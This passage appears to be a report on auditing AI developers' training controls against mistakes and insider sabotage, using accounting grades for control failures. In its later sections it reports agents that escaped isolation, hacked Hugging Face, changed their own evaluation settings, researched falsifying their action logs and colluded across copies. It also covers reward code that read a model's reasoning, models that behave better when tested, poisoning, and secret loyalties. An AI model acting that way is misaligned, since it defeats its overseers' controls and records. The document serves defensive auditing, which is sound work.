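| Grade | Example | Whom the auditor tells in writing | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Requests for changes often give no reason, so reviewers can't compare a change with its purpose | Management | None |
| Significant deficiency | Managers confirm their teams' permissions every quarter without checking them, but few of the unneeded permissions could affect Model A | Management and the board's audit committee | None |
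| Material weakness | 25 people can add code to the main repository without anyone else's approval | Management and the audit committee, before issuing the report | The auditor must report that the controls are not effective |

A single failure in a sample may not count as a deficiency. The PCAOB accepts that an effective control can occasionally fail, because no system gives absolute assurance. The auditor still has to find the cause, because an approval that someone forgot during a power cut is different from one that a manager told an engineer to skip.

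Small deficiencies can also add up to a material weakness when they affect the same thing. Suppose nobody at the example developer compares a contractor's deliveries with the dataset, the folder where staff assemble the data is open to editing, and one person can release examples that the automated screen has flagged. An auditor might call each of these a deficiency, but together they would let that person add 40 poisoned examples under the contractor's name and release them after the screen flags them.

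The PCAOB doesn't require auditors to look for failures less severe than a material weakness, so it tells them not to report that they found none. Under the same rule, a developer that advertised "no deficiencies found" would be making a claim its auditor couldn't make.

### When a second control makes up for a failure

A compensating control is a second control that reduces the harm when the first one fails. It can lower the failure's severity grade, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material problem.

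The company might try to compensate for the 25 people who can bypass approval by having a manager reread 20 random changes every month. About 3,300 changes go through each month, so the manager has roughly a 0.6% chance of seeing a particular one. The review is worth having, but that chance is too low to make up for the missing approval.

Suppose the security department runs a program that compares the code in every training job with the approved versions, and blocks the model's release if they differ. The program could compensate for the weakness, provided that the 25 people can't edit it, its list of approved versions or its results. It would also have to check the approvers against personnel records, because the six administrators among the 25 could approve their own changes from a spare account. The auditor might then lower the grade to a significant deficiency, but only after testing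 the program as thoroughly as any other important control.

Companies often offer a compensating control late in the audit, when they learn that a material weakness is likely. The auditor should ask for evidence that the control was operating before anyone knew it would be needed.

### What a repair has to show

To prove that it has fixed a failure, a company has to show that it found the cause, that the new control would have prevented the failure, and that the control has worked for long enough to test. A new policy alone doesn't prove this. Under Wolters Kluwer's sample sizes, a weekly control needs at least eight weeks and a monthly control two months. Some training controls, such as the final approval of a release, may operate only three times a year. For those, the auditor may have to watch the control each time it operates or rely on planted tests.

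Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, the auditor should check that someone accountable approved the repair plan, that the company made the repair at the right level (model, data or infrastructure), and that it retested the repaired model. The level matters because deleting poisoned examples from a dataset does not change a model already trained on them.

The company also has to check the changes made before it fixed the control. GAO gives the example of a control that fails for one month because of staff turnover. The auditor can rely on the control for the other eleven months and do more direct testing for the month it failed. If, on 1 October, the example developer stops the 25 people from bypassing approval, it still has to check the nearly 27,000 changes staff made in the eight months since the audit period began in February. A program can list every change that reached the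 main repository without a genuine approval, and specialists can read those changes. If a change looks harmful, the company may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training.

If the logs for those months are unreliable, nobody can do this, and the auditor can't give a clean opinion on Model A no matter how good the controls are in November.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

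In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update went wrong without anyone bypassing a control. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

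Several controls ran but didn't help. OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given that version with everyone else's. Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and launched.

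The missing control was a test for sycophancy that could block a release. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, but their work wasn't part of the release process.

An audit beforehand could have found this gap without anyone running the model. The auditor would have found nothing wrong in a sample of approvals, but could have listed the behaviours that the Model Spec discourages and asked which test covers each one and whether a bad result stops the release. Sycophancy would have had no test. The auditor could also have asked what happens when the expert testers have doubts and the numbers look good, and would have learned that the testers couldn't block a release. However, the list of untested behaviours might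 have been long, and the auditor would have had no particular reason to predict that sycophancy would cause trouble two months later.

This was a failure of design, and a material weakness looks like the right grade. The company had no reliable way to catch the problem before release, and it could have affected a great many people, since 500 million used ChatGPT each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The expert testers were the closest thing to a compensating control, but they weren't looking for sycophancy and their doubts didn't stop the launch. OpenAI's monitoring after release worked fairly quickly. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. That limited the harm but came too late to replace a control meant to catch errors before anyone uses the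 model.

The grade depends on how the developer defined "material". If it counted only routes by which one person could change the weights unnoticed, this failure wouldn't be material, because many people knew about the changes and the company approved the result. That definition suits sabotage, but to cover honest mistakes a developer needs to add another criterion, such as any lasting behaviour that contradicts its published description of the model.

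OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. An auditor checking whether it had kept these promises would ask for the results of those tests on later models. The most persuasive evidence would be a release that OpenAI had delayed because its testers were uneasy about the model's behaviour. The auditor could also run the new tests on the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, which should fail them.

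### Anthropic's exposed reasoning text

The error that let Anthropic's reward code read Claude Mythos Preview's private reasoning went against the company's practice. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to its published report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, saying that it still did not train on the model's reasoning. A few months later, it disclosed that it had accidentally trained on Mythos Preview's reasoning.

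Before training, Anthropic checked for tasks that a model could cheat on and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its grading. A separate check looked for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. During training, the monitor looked for bad behaviour in the model's attempts. As Anthropic describes them, these controls examined the tasks and what the model did, but none limited what the graders could read. The simplest way to do that would be software that removes the reasoning text before any grader receives an attempt.

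An auditor could have found the error with a small sample. It affected about 8% of training episodes, so a random sample of 36 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one affected episode, and the 100 that Redwood Research suggests would have made it almost certain. To recognize the error, the auditor would have had to open the exact input that the grader received and know that it shouldn't contain any reasoning. Redwood guesses that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken a few hours, and that one person could have built a reasonably reliable process to catch such faults before training in about two weeks.

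A random sample can easily miss a smaller error of the same kind. Anthropic reported that reward signals had taken Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. A sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including one, and the auditor would have needed about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance. But these episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and all involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse. An auditor who took a few episodes from every kind of task, and extra ones from the end of training, would have had a much better chance of finding one.

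Redwood also proposes a test that could be automated and run on a large scale. A program takes an attempt, changes only the reasoning text, and has the attempt graded again. If the grade changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader is probably reading the reasoning. The example developer could run this test on every grader before training starts, which would catch a rare fault as easily as a common one.

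Opus 4.6 had both errors. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the smaller one, and says the larger one went unnoticed for a long time. Properly fixing the smaller error would have included checking every other training task for the same fault. Either nobody did this check or it missed the larger error.

Grading this failure is harder because nobody knows what it did to the models. Anthropic thinks the error may have affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. One test requires the model to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. When it wrote long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. But it was also much more capable in general, so the error may not have contributed to the higher success rate.

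Anthropic judged that the mistakes it found while developing Mythos Preview, including this one, posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". In accounting terms, that sounds like a significant deficiency. Redwood's article partly supports the lower grade, noting that Anthropic doesn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning when it argues that they are safe.

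A material weakness still seems the better grade. The auditor has to consider what the missing control could have let through, and a fault in what graders could read had already changed the training of three models before anyone noticed. A developer that relied heavily on reading its model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour would have no good argument for a lower grade.

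## Whether the controls would stop a determined insider

The reward-code error at Anthropic and the flattering update at OpenAI were mistakes that nobody was trying to hide. An insider who wants to change Model A secretly is a harder test of the controls. Suppose the example developer has fixed everything its auditor found, so that nobody can add code to the main repository without a second person's approval. How much this helps depends mostly on who the insider is. The controls hinder an employee acting alone, but a chief executive may be able to override them.

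Banerjee and Aarne write that a foreign intelligence service may have recruited the insider, or the insider may have an ideological aim or a personal grievance. They rate an attack by an insider as moderately likely and one by a foreign state as more likely, though a state may well work through an insider. The motive affects what the controls can do, because someone with a grievance often wants damage that everyone will notice, while a spy wants to keep the job and leave nothing suspicious behind.

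### One employee acting alone

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Ohio from 2007 to 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, he began sabotaging the company's systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. By August 2019 his code was crashing servers and preventing colleagues from logging in. He had also written a program to lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The program ran that September, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world.

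A jury convicted Davis Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, which carries up to ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data*. In August a judge sentenced him to four years. The lockout program's name was short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", where Active Directory is the company's list of accounts. A second person who read the program before it ran would almost certainly have asked why it existed.

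The example developer's controls block direct tampering. The scheduler refuses unapproved code, and each job rejects a checkpoint without a valid signature. A lone employee can still propose a harmful change and hope that the reviewer approves it, but the change will permanently carry the employee's name. The controls therefore prevent most unapproved changes, deter people who fear discovery, and expose some harmful approved changes later if anybody becomes suspicious.

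The law may deter insiders less than the sentence Lu received suggests. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested it on an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. Lu crashed servers, which is easy to show a jury, but an engineer who gets 250 poisoned examples approved could say they were a mistake.

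Background checks are also a weak defence. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of employees and managers cheating their own organisations. Among the perpetrators, 88% had no known earlier charge or conviction for fraud. Employers had run background checks in 64% of cases, and 88% of those checks raised no concerns.

Developers don't claim that they can stop the most capable insiders. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), still left sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the company's ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic explained that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The stronger protection against insiders in its policy of the same month therefore seems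 to have been an aim that its defences did not yet meet. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets an aim, calling for safeguards that withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. An auditor would have to find out how far OpenAI has met it.

### Two people working together

Multi-party review assumes that the reviewer is honest and paying attention. Let q be the probability that the reviewer is complicit or inattentive, and c the probability that any other reviewer catches a bad change. Then

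chance that a bad change passes = q + (1 − q)(1 − c)

With q = 0.05 and c = 0.4, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62, or 62%. The 0.4 is a guess, but it is close to how often people's first suggestion was right in the experiment on sabotaged research code.

Complicity contributes very little to this result. If every reviewer were honest and attentive, the change would still pass 60% of the time. If reviewers caught 80% of bad changes, it would pass 24% of the time, with q still at 0.05. A company that assigns reviewers at random therefore gains more from better reviewing than from searching for complicit reviewers.

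But if the author picks the reviewer, an author with an accomplice will pick the accomplice, so q becomes 1 and the change always passes. The outcome then depends on whether at least one of the 40 approvers would agree to help. If each has an independent 1% chance of being willing, there is a 33% chance that at least one is. If each has a 0.1% chance, this falls to about 4%.

| Who reviews the change | Chance that a bad change passes |
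|---|---|
| One reviewer assigned at random | 62% |
| One better reviewer (c = 0.8) assigned at random | 24% |
| An accomplice the author picked | 100% |
| An accomplice the author picked, plus one reviewer assigned at random | 62% |
| Two reviewers assigned at random, who judge independently | 38% |

The last row is probably optimistic, because a second reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may read less carefully. Random assignment is also difficult for specialised work, because if only three people understand a grader, the author knows who is likely to review their work.

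The auditor can search the approval records for approvers who handled an unusually large number of one person's changes. Each of the 260 people who write code at the example developer makes about 154 changes a year, so with random assignment each approver should see about four of any one person's changes. If one approver handled 60, the auditor should ask why. The two may work on the same small team, but that would also mean the company isn't assigning reviewers at random.

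Management's claim about Model A covers only people acting alone, but ACFE found that 49% of its fraud cases involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. The median fraud lasted 12 months in all three categories, so frauds with more perpetrators caused larger losses without going undetected for longer.

Collusion may be rarer in model sabotage than in fraud. Fraudsters can share the money, and many of their accomplices are suppliers or customers, not colleagues. A saboteur has to find a colleague who shares their cause or answers to the same foreign government, and anyone they approach might report them. Separation of duties can't prevent collusion, but it forces the insider to risk being reported.

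### An insider who earns trust first

An insider can also become one of the people who approve changes. XZ Utils is compression software that most Linux systems include, and for years one volunteer maintained it almost alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan started contributing useful work. Other accounts, which may have belonged to whoever was behind Jia Tan, complained that the project was moving too slowly. By 2023 the volunteer had given Jia Tan the authority to approve changes and publish new versions.

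In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take control of many Linux machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about a month later, after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

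A company has some advantages over a volunteer project. It knows its employees' legal identities, and it can require a second approval even for changes by its most senior engineers. These measures might not stop a patient insider, but they would delay the attack and make it take more effort, since the insider would have to do years of good work first.

Relaxing the controls for people who have earned trust would be a mistake. In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $50,000 when the perpetrator had been with the organisation for less than a year and $200,000 when they had been there for more than ten years. Lu had been at his company for almost 12 years. Long-serving staff usually have more access, and their colleagues may check their work less carefully.

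An engineer discovered the XZ backdoor by luck while investigating slow logins. Other developers could then use the project's public history to list and check everything that Jia Tan had contributed. The example developer's logs would allow the same search. But a backdoored model would be no slower than a clean one, so there might be nothing to prompt a search.

### An executive who can authorise exceptions

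Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews meant to check them. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to abuse this power to grow if AI abilities suddenly outpace the rules governing them. A chief executive could use a secretly loyal model to influence policy and public debate, or to run agents that serve the executive's own interests. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what concentrated power can do without accountability.

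*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also lists AI company executives among the people a model might secretly serve. It mentions a deployed model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering certain politically sensitive questions. This shows that a released model can favour one person's opinions, though not that anyone planted a loyalty.

Internal controls are also difficult to apply to executives, because the controls test whether an authorised person approved a change, and an executive is an authorised person. A company is entitled to decide how its model behaves, much as a newspaper decides its editorial line. A loyalty is secret when the company's users, auditors or directors don't know about it. An auditor who checks only for approvals would pass a change that the chief executive ordered and two engineers approved. To catch it, the auditor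 would have to compare the change with the company's published description of the model and ask whether the board knew.

One reply is that an executive can rarely do the work alone. Someone has to write the examples, someone has to approve them, and someone has to release the resulting model. If n people have to know, and each would report it with probability r, then

chance that somebody reports it = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

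With r = 0.1, the chance is 10% for one person, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. Separation of duties raises the chance by increasing n, the number of people involved. But the formula assumes that people decide independently. An executive would choose loyal staff and might tell each of them only part of the plan. An executive who can have AI agents do the work may not need anyone else to know.

Another reply is that overrides leave records. If a regulator holds copies of the log roots, an executive can't have an entry deleted unnoticed. The system can also report each override directly to the board, but this helps only if directors read the reports and are willing to question an executive who may have helped choose them. Enron's executives committed fraud even though the company had a board, an audit committee and an outside auditor.

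Controls do the least to prevent sabotage by an executive. They can delay the sabotage and make it harder to hide, but only if someone the executive doesn't control holds the evidence and acts on it.

### What company fraud suggests

Accountants have worried about override for decades. In ACFE's fraud data, investigators named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, compared with 33% for a lack of controls and 18% for a lack of management review. Override was about as common in frauds by ordinary employees as in frauds by executives. Executives were responsible for only 16% of cases, but their frauds caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for employees, and lasted a median of 23 months, compared with eight.

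Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audits found 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits no more than 3%, although 83% of the organisations had external audits of their accounts. These figures cover only frauds that were discovered and investigated, and they don't measure how many people audits deterred. Still, they are evidence against relying mainly on an outside auditor to find a saboteur.

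Some kinds of audit appear to limit fraud better than others. Organisations with an external audit of their internal controls had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without one, and discovered frauds after 12 months instead of 16. Organisations that used surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for those that did not, and discovered frauds after eight months instead of 16. Well-run organisations may be more likely to hold surprise audits, so the audits may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the difference is a reason for an auditor of training controls to make some tests unannounced.

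Published opinions on controls have a poor record of warning about weaknesses. In 2012 the accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and the share was falling over time. Larger companies and clients of large audit firms were less likely to have reported them. Most of the weaknesses became public only after the damage, and an AI developer's might never become public, because a backdoor doesn't have to produce an error that forces a correction.

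### Whistleblowers and the board

More than half of the tips in ACFE's study came from employees. Controls and whistleblowers can support each other. If the example developer had no approval rule and an executive told an engineer to add some training examples, the engineer might see nothing wrong. With the rule in place, an instruction to skip approval would clearly break it, and the engineer would have something specific to report.

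Employees also need a safe way to report misconduct. Of the whistleblowers who bypassed formal channels, 32% went first to their direct supervisor, which doesn't help if the supervisor ordered the misconduct. Organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without one. ACFE also says that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip, on the grounds that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received the training. This exaggerates the effect, because 67% of the organisations trained their employees.

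Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting from employees. California's SB 53 has a similar rule for large AI developers. They must share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. But the law's protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a data pipeline and notices something strange might not qualify. A developer could close this gap by opening its reporting channel to all staff and contractors.

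The auditor can test the reporting channel like any other control. With an independent director's agreement, the auditor submits a harmless report accusing a senior executive and tracks where it goes. If it reaches that executive's inbox, the channel is badly designed. If it reaches the board and nobody responds for six weeks, the design may be sound, but the control isn't operating.

### AI agents that write, review and run changes

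So far the insiders have been people, but agents now do much of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still made the main decisions about training and release.

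Other AI systems do most of the checking of AI agents' work. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of them. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors send between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions for further review. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which would benefit from stricter oversight, but they take these numbers from the companies' own publications.

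An agent could do harm because a person told it to, or because training gave it goals that its developer didn't intend. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent with such unintended goals might tamper with its successor's training to pass them on. They think current models probably can't do this but may soon be able to. Pistillo and colleagues describe a cycle in which each generation of models is more capable and less trustworthy than the last.

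OpenAI's agents got past its controls in July 2026. The company was testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards off to see their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI says they got around the controls that isolated them and broke into both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. According to an OpenAI account that the blogger thezvi quoted in November, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

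Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to fool the program that scored their tests. METR, which spent six days at OpenAI, also found that the agents had done extensive research on falsifying the records of their actions. For an auditor, this is as worrying as the break-in, because almost every test of training controls relies on records.

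A detective control worked early, but people misjudged the result. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents but decided not to stop the evaluation. The main attack began on 8 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. An auditor would ask whether the staff on call had a written rule for stopping an evaluation. If they didn't, the control was badly designed, even though the alert came early.

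OpenAI's report also says that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. The company had a suitable control but wasn't using it in the research environment. A developer that applies strict access rules only to production systems has the same weakness.

In August, OpenAI tightened permissions and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also brought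 in four outside organisations to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

These measures mostly monitor and confine agents. An auditor of training controls would add a separation of duties, so that no agent could change the settings for its own evaluation or for the evaluation of any model built from the same base.

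Deterrence works poorly on AI agents because a company can't threaten them with dismissal or prison, but they are easier to control than people in other ways. A developer can log everything an agent does, give it no standing permissions, and test thousands of copies with staged opportunities to misbehave. It can also log what employees tell their agents to do, so a person who uses agents for sabotage has to avoid leaving a written instruction. Delaney and colleagues recommend tests in which a model deliberately tries to get past all the company's controls, because its success rate measures how much opportunity those controls leave. However, models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them, so a good result in a staged test is weaker evidence than it looks.

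### Whether two copies of a model count as two parties

If one agent writes a change to Model A's grader and a second agent running on the same model approves it, the log will show two accounts. This should not count as multi-party review, which requires two parties who can judge the change independently.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 40% of bad changes and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. Two copies that always miss the same changes would still miss 40%. Real copies probably fall in between, because their instructions differ and their answers vary by chance, so a second copy is worth having as a check for slips.

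Review by a copy of the same model is much less useful against sabotage, because a backdoor or secret loyalty in the author's weights is also in the reviewer's. In the collusion model, q may be small for ordinary changes but close to 1 for the change that carries out the sabotage. The July incident also gives little reason to expect copies to check each other. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had communicated, and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Most of the activity came from one model.

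An auditor should count all copies of a model as one party when a control depends on independence. Using a different model from the same company helps somewhat, but both may have learned from the same data and graders. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack alongside the research model. A model from another company is more independent, since an insider at one developer is unlikely to have tampered with both, but the *Phantom Transfer* experiments showed that one company's model can pass a bias to another's through training data. The developer would also have to let a competitor's model read its training code.

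Requiring a person to approve every change becomes impractical as agents produce more of them. If agents increased the example developer's number of changes tenfold, each approver would need about 30 hours a day to review them carefully.

A reasonable compromise is to have agents review every change and require people to approve those that could do the most damage, such as changes to graders, data mixtures, permissions, evaluation settings and release steps. The example developer makes 900 grader changes a year, or fewer than 23 for each approver, which leaves time to read them properly. Management would then have to narrow its claim about Model A, because agents alone would have approved the other changes. The company should also have people read a random sample of those other changes, since a harmful change may not look important.

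### Reporting insider risk to regulators

Outsiders currently learn little about these controls. California and New York require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models. Delaney and colleagues think these rules leave companies a lot of discretion, and propose a common format for the reports companies produce under them. A developer would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

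Under the format, the developer would report separately on the means, motive and opportunity of people and of AI agents. For people, it would describe its vetting, count the employees and contractors at each level of access, and list security violations even when nobody meant any harm. It would also report how many people its insider-risk programme had flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allow. For agents, it would report how much of their code it merges without human review, whether they can expand their own access, and what share of known bad behaviour its monitors catch. It would disclose any role that AI plays in approving training runs.

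Delaney and colleagues recommend giving the section on human insiders to regulators in confidence, because a public version could help an attacker. They acknowledge that reports can't replace technical safeguards and are useful only if regulators can assess them.

An auditor could make such reports more reliable by checking their numbers. If the example developer told a regulator that 30 people could change a run that might become a product, the auditor could compare that figure with the number of people who had effective access. Before the repairs, the developer would have reported in good faith that nobody could bypass approval, when 25 people could.
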